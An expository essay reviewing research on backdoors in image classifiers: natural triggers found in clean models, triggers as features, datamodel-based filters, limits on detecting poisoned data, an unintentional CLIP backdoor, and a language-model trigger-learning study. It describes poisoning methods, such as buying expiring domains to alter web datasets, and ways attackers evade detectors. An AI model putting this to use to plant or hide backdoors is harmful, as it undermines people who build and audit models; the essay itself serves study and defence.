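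Because their definition allows any regulation space, they also searched the space of frequencies and found a type of trigger that was not in their catalogue of planted attacks. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, with broad areas of colour in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. The search replaced some of the frequencies with a fixed pattern and transformed the result back into an image. With a limit of β = 0.05, they found triggers that sent an average of 89.40 percent of inputs to one chosen class across the twenty CIFAR-10 models. The change lies mostly in the high frequencies and looks like raindrops or ripples on water.

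The frequency trigger is good evidence that the definition does more than relabel known attacks, because the definition guided the search that found a new one. However, in tests with a single victim class, the search failed for two of the five pairs of classes.

### Pasting in half of another picture

The composite trigger has the highest success rate in the table, but there is less reason to call it a backdoor than any of the others. Tao and his co-authors call the result "not surprising", because replacing half of an image with content from another class is very likely to change the model's classification. It is likely to change a person's classification too, and when it does, the trigger fails the fourth condition.

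In the planted version, the model labels a picture that combines a car and an airplane as "cat", which is plainly an error because the picture contains no cat. In the natural version, the optimizer can fill half the picture with anything that raises the score for the target class, including parts of an object from that class. In the paper's illustration, the inserted half looks like part of an airplane. If the target class is "airplane", the model's label matches something in the picture.

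Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, provide some evidence on how people judge such pictures. They showed 81 people blends of two CIFAR-10 images, told them the two classes and asked them to estimate the proportions. For equal blends, the typical answer was about half and half. People were least confident about these, with an average confidence of 0.63, compared with 0.79 for blends of one part to nine. Judgments varied a lot between pictures, and people rated one equal blend of a bird and a cat as 99 percent bird.

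The images were transparent overlays, not two halves side by side, and participants did not have to choose one label. But the typical participant did not simply keep seeing the original class. For halves side by side, the natural answer is probably that the picture shows two things, an answer that a classifier limited to one label per image cannot give.

The 50 percent limit therefore allows triggers that the original definition would exclude. Removing composite triggers would lower the total of 315, but it would not overturn the finding that natural backdoors are common. Every CIFAR-10 model also had a patch trigger within the 6 percent limit, which is small enough that the original object usually stays recognizable. The lowest success rate among these patch triggers was 75.89 percent.

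The same doubt applies to some of the text triggers. A limit of ten words is generous for a short review, and one of the example reviews has only 29 words. Its trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", changes the model's classification from negative to positive. A person would still read the review as negative, so the trigger passes the test, but ordinary words of praise are hardly a hidden signal. They are relevant to sentiment and the model gives them too much weight, whereas "tomatoes" should have no weight at all.

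### Whether every universal patch becomes a backdoor

An obvious objection is that the definition just renames universal adversarial perturbations. Tao and colleagues reply that such perturbations are narrower in scope because they change pixels directly, limit each change to a small bound and have no particular target class. They therefore exclude patches, warps and composite images, which a general account of backdoors has to include.

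This reply shows that "backdoor" in their sense covers more than "universal perturbation" in the original sense, but many universal perturbations still meet their definition. Their Class III consists of triggers with a bound on the largest change to a pixel, so a universal perturbation with a target class fits there. In the same passage they cite work on targeted universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that even perturbations without a chosen target tend to push most images into a few dominant classes. If one such perturbation makes the model classify most dog images as "cow", it meets the definition for that pair of classes.

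The adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues fits Tao's definition even more closely, because it has a target class and no bound on how much each pixel changes. With cross-entropy, the exploitation loss is the negative of the quantity they maximized. If the sticker is within the size limit and people still see a banana, a clean network that classifies the image as a toaster has a backdoor in Tao's sense.

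Chen and colleagues' distinction by origin would separate cases that Tao's definition treats alike. The drawback is that whether something is a backdoor would again depend on the model's history, not on its behaviour alone.

The definition as written is even broader, because it also counts ordinary adversarial examples as backdoors. Let g be the function that takes any photograph and adds small pixel changes computed to make this classifier answer "cow". The changes differ between photographs, but g is still a single function from images to images. If the classifier is easy to fool, it will answer "cow" for nearly every dog photograph changed by g, while people still see dogs, so g meets all four conditions.

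Tao and his co-authors want to include dynamic and input-aware triggers, which vary, so they cannot require the same pattern on every image. Their search avoids the problem in practice because it considers only a fixed pattern, a small network or a single adjustable layer. The definition needs a similar restriction, for instance that an attacker can apply g without access to the model or new optimization for each input. It would then exclude adversarial examples made one at a time but still include every reliable universal patch with a target class.

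This last result fits the aim of Tao and colleagues, who set out to show that an attacker can do with a clean model what a poisoner does with a tampered one. A universal patch lets the attacker do this. But if all 54 models have at least one backdoor, the word no longer distinguishes one model from another, and reporting that a model has a backdoor is almost uninformative. A useful report would have to include the trigger's size, how often it works and which classes it affects. Tao and colleagues already make this kind of comparison when they call a model more vulnerable if a smaller trigger works on it.

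### How far the comparison with software goes

Tao and his co-authors base their definition on a comparison with software. Testers look for known kinds of weakness before a program goes into use, and developers build standard protections into every version. Tao and his co-authors propose doing the same for models, using the catalogue of planted attacks as a guide to where clean models may be weak and making some form of hardening part of normal training.

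Chen and colleagues, who apply the comparison to models that read program code, add that a user can set off a natural trigger by accident, for instance by choosing a certain variable name. Ordinary software bugs often cause harm this way, and a definition that requires an attacker leaves out such accidents. Chen and colleagues also found that natural triggers in code models were less effective than planted ones, so the statement in Tao's preprint that both "can be equally exploited" does not hold in every case.

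But the comparison supports "vulnerability" better than "backdoor". In software, "vulnerability" is the general term, and a backdoor is normally a vulnerability that someone put there on purpose. The works that Tao and colleagues cite follow this usage. The two cited for flaws planted by adversaries have "backdoor" in their titles, and the two cited for accidental flaws have "vulnerability" or "vulnerabilities". Tao and colleagues' full term, "backdoor vulnerability", is a compromise. Applying the comparison consistently would lead to a term close to "natural vulnerability", which TrojAI's evaluators chose. Their term is so broad that it would need the added condition that one trigger works on most inputs.

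The comparison is also loose because g describes a change to the input, not a faulty statement in a program, as Tao and his co-authors suggest. Finding g is more like finding a file that crashes the program. The tester then knows that something is wrong, but not which part of the program to repair. A developer who has found the patch for VGG16 has no faulty line to delete and has to retrain the network or filter its inputs.

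### An attack that needs no poisoning

The practical argument for the wide definition is that the narrow one can lead people to overlook a risk. Tao and colleagues write that backdoors "are not tied to poisoning", although researchers first encountered them in poisoned models. A company that downloads a model from a trusted source, or trains one on data it has checked, may wrongly conclude that it is safe from backdoors. An attacker can download the same model, search it for a natural trigger and print that trigger as a patch. In the team's tests, 300 ImageNet photographs or 100 CIFAR-10 images were enough to find most types of trigger, and defences designed for planted backdoors were largely ineffective against natural ones.

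The charge is a fair criticism of how people use the narrow definition, but less so of the definition itself. Vassilev and colleagues classify this attack under evasion, so a company that guards against every kind of attack in their catalogue would not overlook it. The risk comes from treating a clean history as proof that no trigger exists, which is a mistake under either definition.

Poisoning also lets the attacker choose the trigger. An attacker who only wants a model to output a chosen class can search for a trigger instead, but has to use whatever the optimizer finds. Someone who wants the trigger to be a yellow Post-it, or a name that reviewers will write without any prompting, usually still has to plant it by poisoning.

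Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, extend the behaviour-based use of "backdoor". They too reject the assumption that deployed models are safe from backdoors because the known attacks require tampering with the data or the model. Their attacker can only send the model images and read its answers. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, searches for changes in brightness, colour or shape that make the answers differ between two groups of images. The attacker then uses these differences to make the model do a second job. In separate tests, they used a handwritten-digit classifier to recognize a letter and a filter for sexual images to sort faces by demographic group.

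They describe this as activating a backdoor that is already present, without installing anything. It would not count as a backdoor under Tao's definition, which requires a trigger that makes the model give most inputs of a class the same wrong label. Here the attacker reads a hidden correlation out of the model's scores, and the model need not make a consistent mistake. The most similar attack Cerreta and Costa identify is adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker adds a fixed pattern to every input to make a model perform a different task.

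## The view that a trigger is a feature like any other

Tao and his co-authors look for triggers in finished models, but a developer who has the training data can try to remove an attacker's images before training. Many defences do this by treating poisoned images as outliers among clean ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a planted trigger is one more feature that predicts a label, much as whiskers predict "cat". They conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can separate a trigger from the features already in the dataset.

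### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues base their case on two ImageNet examples. In one, they acted as the attacker and pasted hats made with a graphics tool onto some of the training photographs of cats. They did not change the labels, which were still correct. A classifier trained on this dataset is more likely to predict "cat" when someone adds a hat to a photograph, and it labels a dog in a hat as a cat. This is a planted clean-label backdoor, but hats already appear occasionally in ImageNet, and the altered dataset looks plausible. The researchers admit that their pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, but say that careful editing or an image generator could produce hats that a person would not notice.

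In the other example, nobody altered the dataset. Most photographs in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. When Khaddaj and colleagues added a ball to a photograph of a fish, the classifier labeled it "tennis ball". A post about *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes the trigger as just a small yellow circle. Earlier researchers had found a similar case in CIFAR-10, where pasting antlers onto images of other classes made models more likely to classify them as "deer".

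Khaddaj and colleagues write that the tennis ball is a backdoor attack "by most definitions", but it doesn't meet NIST's definitions. It is hard to say whether it meets Tao's, because Khaddaj and colleagues give no success rate for either example. A realistic tennis ball also raises the same difficulty as Tao's composite triggers, since the label "tennis ball" matches something in the picture. The plain yellow circle is a better example, because a person would not take it for a ball. Antlers are an even weaker example of a hidden trigger than the realistic ball, since they are part of what makes a deer recognizable.

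### Four assumptions behind existing defences

If triggers and features are the same kind of thing, every defence must rely on some assumption about how they differ, and an attacker who breaks that assumption should get past the defence. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four groups by the assumption each relies on.

The largest group of defences relies on a network's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it turns an image before choosing a label. These defences assume that poisoned images have different representations from clean ones, and they remove the outliers. Other researchers have built attacks that undermine this assumption by using poisoned images whose representations are similar to those of clean images.

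Some defences rely on assumptions about the trigger. Trigger inversion, for example, works best if the trigger is small, but a larger object such as a hat can also serve as a trigger without arousing much suspicion in a photograph.

A third approach, used by Inverse Self-Paced Learning (2021), assumes that training on poisoned images does not make a model more accurate on clean ones. This assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a dog labeled "cow". It can fail for clean-label attacks, because a correctly labeled photograph of a cat in a hat still teaches the model something about cats.

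The last group assumes that every feature a model needs occurs in more clean images than the attacker can alter. The defender can then split the data into many parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote of their predictions. An attacker who alters a few images can change only a few votes, so the defender can prove that no attack below a certain size will change the result. But many useful features occur in only a handful of photographs, and models trained on small parts of the data miss them. In practice the guarantee covers few poisoned images unless the defender accepts a large loss of accuracy. This defence weakens all rare features without trying to tell planted ones from natural ones.

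### How strong a feature is

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They choose this assumption because it is tied to the attack's success. If the dataset contained a stronger feature, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

They define a feature as any function φ that assigns 1 to images that have some property and 0 to all others. Its support is the set of training images to which it assigns 1. For the red square, the support is the set of stamped photographs. The output function g(k) describes how well a model handles images with the feature after training on exactly k others that have it:

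g(k) = E[ f(z; S′) | S′ contains exactly k images with the feature, and z is not in S′ ].

Here S′ is a random part of the training set, z is a random image from the support, and f is the margin, the score for z's label minus the highest score for any other label. For a stamped dog, the label in the poisoned dataset is "cow", so a high margin means that the trigger works. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

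s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose that 40 training photographs have a red square and the label "cow", and another 40 photographs of various animals happen to show a wooden fence. A model trained on a random half of the data is trained on about 20 of each.

| Training photographs with the feature, k | g(k) for the red square | g(k) for the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 2.00 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 2.20 |
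| 21 | −0.7 | 2.21 |

At k = 20, the red square has a strength of 0.3 and the fence 0.01. Adding one more stamped photograph makes the model noticeably more likely to label other stamped photographs "cow", while adding one more photograph with a fence makes almost no difference.

The formal assumption compares the trigger with every other feature φ that has the same number p of supporting images. If each model trains on a share α of the data, the assumption requires that

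s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some δ > 0. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it as follows. Without any poisoned images, a model should respond poorly to the trigger, so g(0) is low. After a successful attack, g(p) is high. The curve must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between.

This argument shows that the curve is steep somewhere, but the assumption requires it to be steep at αp. It also doesn't show that the curve is steeper than that of every natural feature. The premise that g(0) is low leaves out the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found. Khaddaj and colleagues say in passing that they would regard a model with such a trigger as already compromised. Their method could not find the cause, because an optimized patch that appears in no training image has no support.

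### From datamodels to a list of suspects

Computing a feature's strength directly requires knowing which images have the feature, and that is what a defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which predict a model's output on an image from the list of examples it trained on. A datamodel for image z gives every training image i a weight w_z[i], such that

E[f(z; S′)] ≈ the sum of w_z[i] over all images i in S′.

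A positive weight means that including image i in training tends to help models classify z. To find the weights, the researchers train many models on random subsets of the dataset, record each one's margin on z, and fit a linear function to the results.

The strength of any feature can then be estimated by averaging weights. For each image z that has the feature, they take the mean weight of the training images with the feature, subtract the mean weight of those without it, and average the differences over all such z. The subtraction is necessary because the random parts all have the same size, so an extra image with the feature takes the place of one without it. They prove that the error of the estimate is at most C·√ε·n^¼, where n is the number of training images, ε is the mean squared error of the datamodels and C is a constant.

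The weights for all n images, one row per image, form an n × n matrix, which for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 rows and 2.5 billion entries. Poisoned images help models classify one another, so the entries where their rows and columns cross should be unusually large. The task is to find the p images for which these entries have the largest sum, after correcting for images that help with everything. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that these are exactly the poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a margin of δ > 2pC·√ε·n^¼. For 750 poisoned images among 50,000, the margin must exceed about 22,400·C·√ε. Only extremely accurate datamodels could meet that condition, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

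An exact search is also impractical. The defender does not know p, and even a commercial solver took days on a simplified version of the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start with a random set of images and repeatedly make the swap that increases the sum most, until no swap helps. They do this 1,000 times for each of ten set sizes between 10 and 5,120. An image's suspicion score depends on how often it appears in the final sets, with smaller sets counting for more. They then remove the 10 percent of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

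### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

They tested the method on eight attacks, all on CIFAR-10, and trained 100,000 small networks for each attack on random halves of the poisoned data. Training one network took about 40 seconds, and each setting took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. The triggers were small artificial patterns, such as a black pixel or a 3 × 3 black square in the corner. Some attacks used three patterns, with one in each poisoned training image and all three together at test time.

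The table shows two AUROCs, each the chance (here in percent) that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Scoring at random would give 50. The "assumption check" uses the true list of poisoned images to test whether the trigger's estimated strength is concentrated on them. The "suspicion score" column shows how well the search did without that list. The last three columns give attack success rates.

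| Attack | Poisoned share | Assumption check | Suspicion score | No defence | After their filter | After Inverse Self-Paced Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False labels | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2. False labels | 5% | 60.9 | 92.3 | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 3. False labels | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4. False labels | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
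| 5. Clean labels, perturbed images | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 6. Clean labels, perturbed images | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 7. Clean labels | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 8. Clean labels | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

The filter worked against all eight attacks. The suspicion scores were far from perfect, especially for attack 3, but the remaining poisoned images were evidently too few for a model to learn the trigger. Attack 1 still succeeded about 88 percent of the time against Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, two defences that look for outliers in the internal representation. It was not designed to evade them, so the assumption that poisoned images are outliers can fail even when the trigger is simple.

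However, Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better than the new filter against the first six attacks, and it cost less accuracy on clean images. It did worse only against attacks 7 and 8, which added the trigger to correctly labelled images and left them otherwise unaltered. Khaddaj and colleagues predicted this failure, but they did not find it in attacks 5 and 6, which were also clean-label. In those two, the attacker first perturbed the images to make their true class harder to recognize, so the images probably taught the model less about that class. The evidence therefore supports their explanation of why defences fail more strongly than it supports their filter as a general replacement.

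The assumption check initially failed for attack 2, with an AUROC of 60.9. Of the 50,000 training images, 2,500 carried the trigger, so a random half contained about 1,250. Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the margin for models that had seen between 1,228 and 1,242 poisoned images and found it flat, apparently because the models had learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. A trigger that worked 96 percent of the time had a strength of almost zero, because strength measures how fast g is rising, not how high it is. When the researchers instead trained on random subsets of 30 percent, which contained about 750 poisoned images, the AUROC rose to 99.3. They used this setup for the remaining tests on attack 2 and removed 20 percent of the images instead of 10.

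The repair would be hard in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge could only repeat the analysis with several subset sizes, training up to 100,000 more models each time, and wouldn't know which result to trust. An attacker who can poison more images might do so to make the trigger look weak.

Later work has sometimes treated the assumption as better established than it is. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), which describes another defence against poisoned data, takes it as validated that backdoor attacks correspond to the strongest feature in the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues checked this on one small dataset with artificial triggers, and did not run their filter on the ImageNet hats that motivated it. Research on text gives the broader idea some independent support. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning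 Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also treats triggers as correlations in the training data, and reports a nearly perfect defence against attacks that insert words.

### Whether anyone has proved that triggers are indistinguishable

Khaddaj and colleagues use the hats and the tennis ball to illustrate their claim that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features. They write that they "show" this, but the results they prove are about estimating strength and searching the matrix.

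A short argument establishes a limited version of the claim. Suppose an attacker's dataset of cats in hats is identical, image for image, to one that somebody collected honestly. A detector that sees only the images and labels must classify both datasets the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. But this argument requires only that the honest dataset be possible, and such a dataset may be extremely unlikely. Nobody expects honest photographers to produce 1,000 mislabelled pictures with the same red square in the corner. That expectation is an assumption about natural data, so Khaddaj and colleagues are right that detection requires such an assumption, though how much a defender has to assume is still an open question.

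Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a more general result. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether an attacker replaces part of the training data. The detector sees the whole training set and, unlike any real defender, also knows the exact probability distribution of clean examples. It must keep its chance of error below α for every permitted combination of clean data and attack. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no detector can guarantee to do better than guessing. If there are |X| possible inputs and |X| is large, the training set must contain at least about

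√( β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

examples, where β limits how much the distributions of clean and poisoned examples may overlap. For an error of 10 percent and β = 0.001, this is more than 10^3,697 images for CIFAR-10 and more than 10^181,252 for ImageNet. Only for very small tables of data, such as the Iris collection of flower measurements, is the required number modest.

So even perfect knowledge of what clean images look like is not enough for detection. This is a stronger claim than that of Khaddaj and colleagues, who attributed the difficulty to the lack of a good description of how natural images are distributed. The exception is when β = 0, meaning that no poisoned example could ever occur as a clean one. The bound then disappears and detection is possible. The red square comes close to this case, unlike the hats.

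The theorem is also about the worst case. For any detector, some clean distribution and attack will defeat it, but the attack may differ from one detector to the next. Pichler and colleagues give a toy example in which a detector tests whether the data look normal along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction shifts the poisoned points so that nothing changes along it, and the test misses them, although they make up about half of the 150 points. The enormous numbers for image collections come from counting every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which are noise. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a detector has to be built with some kind of attacker in mind.

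A similar assumption appears in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which defines detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker alters a function so that it gives a different output on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger is drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily. The attacker must also choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Without this rule, the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor and "alter" it by removing the backdoor, and nothing about the two functions would determine which was the backdoored one.

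A planted trigger need not stay secret, however. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, so that the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, correctly sorted into triggers and harmless inputs, can run the same training and learn the rule too. If a rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the attacker cannot install it either. Kaneko tested two rules that depended on a secret key, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy key, both attacker and defender succeeded as the number of examples grew, while with a hard key both stayed at chance. However, the defender's examples must already be sorted, a task that Khaddaj and colleagues consider ill-defined without assumptions. Kaneko's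 result also applies only to reconstructing a trigger rule from such examples, not to detecting that a model has one.

### What a filter removes from clean data

Every dataset has a strongest feature, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Khaddaj and colleagues' filter removes a fixed share of the images, so it would remove 5,000 from a clean copy of CIFAR-10. They don't report testing it on clean data, and all eight of their settings contain an attack. Pichler and colleagues criticise the whole field for almost always evaluating defences on backdoored models and not reporting how often they raise a false alarm on clean ones.

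On clean data, the filter would probably remove unusual but legitimate images, because it flags strong features. A feature is strong if each further example of it helps the model a great deal with the others, and Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare breed of dog as a natural case. When they object to defences based on voting, they say that models need such images. In their experiments, the filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for Inverse Self-Paced Learning. Part of this loss may come from having less training data.

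Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, examined what a filter flags in data that they had not poisoned. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions on the web. An attacker can plant a patch trigger in a CLIP model by poisoning only 0.01 percent of its data. With so few poisoned images, the nearest neighbours of each one in a random batch are nearly always clean images that the model represents quite differently. The filter therefore flags images that are much further from their neighbours than those neighbours are from theirs. It relies on a version of the assumption that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones. This worked well with one of the two network designs they tried, where the AUROC was at least 97 for all ten attacks. The filter was less reliable with the other design, where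 the AUROC fell to about 71 for a clean-label attack.

Huang and colleagues ran the filter on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and found two kinds of anomaly among the highest-scoring images. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which had kept the captions of the lost pictures. Others were similar pictures of birthday cakes, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number. There were 798 of these cake pictures, about 0.03 percent of the dataset, which is three times the share an attacker needs for a patch trigger. Using a form of trigger inversion, they recovered a patch for the cake caption from their own CLIP model, and it worked on 92 percent of ImageNet test images. A patch recovered from a publicly released model worked on 99 percent.

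They call this an unintentional backdoor, and it is the best evidence that a filter designed to catch planted triggers also catches natural ones. The success rates alone don't prove that the cakes caused the backdoor, because Tao and colleagues found effective patches in every clean model they searched. The public model was also trained on CC12M, a different and larger dataset than CC3M, which is where the count of 798 cakes comes from. A convincing test would be to remove the cakes, retrain the model and check whether the patch still works.

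Whether the cakes are a false positive depends on how a backdoor is defined, but a developer can delete them either way, because hundreds of near-copies with the same caption are of little use. The same policy wouldn't make sense for ImageNet's tennis balls, because a filter that removed every image supporting the yellow-ball feature would remove most of the class. The developer has to decide whether a feature is part of what the label means, and can't settle that by measuring how strong the feature is or how far its images are from others.

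### Whether it helps to know where the data came from

The argument about identical datasets applies to detectors that see only the data. A developer who also knows who took each photograph, who labelled it and whether anyone changed it afterwards can tell the two datasets of cats in hats apart. With these records, the developer can decide whether the trigger is a backdoor under the attacker-based definition. The records don't help with the tennis ball, because they would show no tampering and the trigger would still work.

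Such records hardly exist for data from the web. Curators typically distribute a list of links instead of the images, so whoever controls an address can change the picture after the curators have chosen it. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of a web-scale dataset by buying expiring domains for about $10. Links also decay quickly, and Huang and colleagues could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's image-caption pairs. Where they found the "no longer available" placeholders, the image at the address had changed while its caption stayed the same. A developer could catch later substitutions by storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it enters the list.

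A fingerprint wouldn't reveal an attacker who was involved from the start. Someone could put hats on real cats, photograph them and post the pictures with accurate captions. The records and labels would all be correct, and the photographs would differ from any other cat owner's only in why they were taken. Records of the data also don't help against backdoors that don't change the data, such as those of Goldwasser and colleagues. They point out that methods that look for statistical outliers would miss these backdoors too.

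## Do universal adversarial patches come from the data or from the model?

A patch that an optimizer finds in a clean model usually appears in no training photograph, so it can't be explained from records of the photographs. It may still come from the data. Suppose that cows in the training photographs tend to have a certain fine texture in their coats. A patch that concentrates this texture would make the classifier answer "cow", and it would be close to a shortcut, because it exploits a cue that predicts the label. Alternatively, the patch might exploit a direction in which one network's weights happen to be sensitive, and then it would not work on another network trained on the same photographs. A developer can try to fix the data in the first case, but only a change to the network or its training would help in the second.

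### Training on perturbed and relabelled photographs

The best-known argument for the data comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

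and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature non-robust if it helps predict an image's class but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. An animal's outline survives small pixel changes, while a faint texture may not. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds of feature. On this account, an attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an image's non-robust features so that they indicate another class.

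Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Change the pixels slightly until the classifier assigns the image to its target class.
4. Replace the true label with the target class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

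The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, who could not learn the correct classes from it. Yet the new network classified 63.3 percent of the ordinary test images correctly when the targets were random, and 43.7 percent when they followed a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network scored 87.9 percent with random targets and 64.4 percent with the fixed rule.

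The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but better evidence. With random targets, the small changes may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and the network could learn a little from those. Under the fixed rule, every dog might have the label "frog", so a network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify test dogs as frogs. The network can succeed only by learning from the small changes, and what it learns has to apply to unaltered images. The changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and predict their classes.

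Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent. They also repeated a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and his co-authors rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that classified 42.2 percent of images correctly under an attack that could change each pixel by 3 steps out of 255, compared with 3.7 percent for a normal network. At 8 steps, its accuracy was only 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for the attack-resistant network used to rebuild the images. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. They conclude that the features a network uses depend on how it processes images as well as on the dataset.

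Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example comes from the data. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Their own experiment used changes tailored to individual images, so it does not settle what a universal patch exploits.

### Universal perturbations that resemble the target class

Universal perturbations look more like features than perturbations tailored to a single image do. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, gave a network a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared its scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those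 for the photograph, so the network responded to the photograph much as it would to background noise. The pattern reversed for a perturbation tailored to one photograph, which had little effect by itself and worked only in combination with that photograph.

If the photographs act as noise, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tried three collections unrelated to the network's training set, including one of scenery. These perturbations worked nearly as well as those computed from ImageNet photographs, and on close inspection some contained shapes like sea lions. This suggests the perturbation reflects something the network has learned about sea lions.

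Their transfer results do not fit so well. They computed a "sea lion" perturbation for each of five ImageNet-trained networks and tested it on the other four. The table gives the percentage of images that each network then classified as sea lions.

| Computed for | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.61 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 62.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
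| VGG16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 82.90 | 13.69 | 0.01 |
| VGG19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 44.53 | 75.61 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 70.20 |

Only the two VGG networks, which have nearly the same design, responded much to each other's perturbations. If the perturbations showed a cue that any network would learn from ImageNet's sea lions, the other networks should have responded too. The cues could still come from the data if the photographs contain many of them and each design learns different ones, but then the network's design is also part of the cause.

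In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran the relabelling experiment with universal perturbations, using ten broad ImageNet classes such as dogs, birds and trucks. A network trained on images with perturbations tailored to each image reached 74.5 percent accuracy on normal test images. A network trained on images with universal perturbations reached 23.2 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to independently trained networks than the tailored ones did.

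This is surprising because the universal perturbations looked much more meaningful than the ordinary ones. When enlarged, they showed recognizable birds' and cats' heads, and the parts that a person could recognize had the most effect on the network. They also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while ordinary perturbations became useless after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues then varied the number of images for which a single perturbation had to work. The new network's accuracy fell from 74.5 percent with one image to 34.3 percent with 16 and 19.1 percent with 256. The perturbations clearly resembled the target class only from about 64 images on, after most of the useful signal had gone.

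The low accuracy may partly result from the method, which adds the same pattern to many images and gives them all one label. Gu and his co-authors planted their backdoors the same way. A new network can fit such a training set by learning the exact pattern, as it would learn a red square, without learning anything that helps it classify ordinary birds. This objection doesn't apply to the transfer results, which also suggest that universal perturbations rely less on features that networks share.

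### Interference between features

The main account that starts from the model concerns how networks store what they learn. Inside a network, an image becomes a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may need thousands of features. It can fit them in by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i in an image and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then the reading for "cow" is

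a_cow + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · v_cow),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It normally stays small, because few features are present in any one photograph. But an attacker can change many at once. If 400 features each overlap with "cow" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2 to the reading, although none of them has anything to do with cows.

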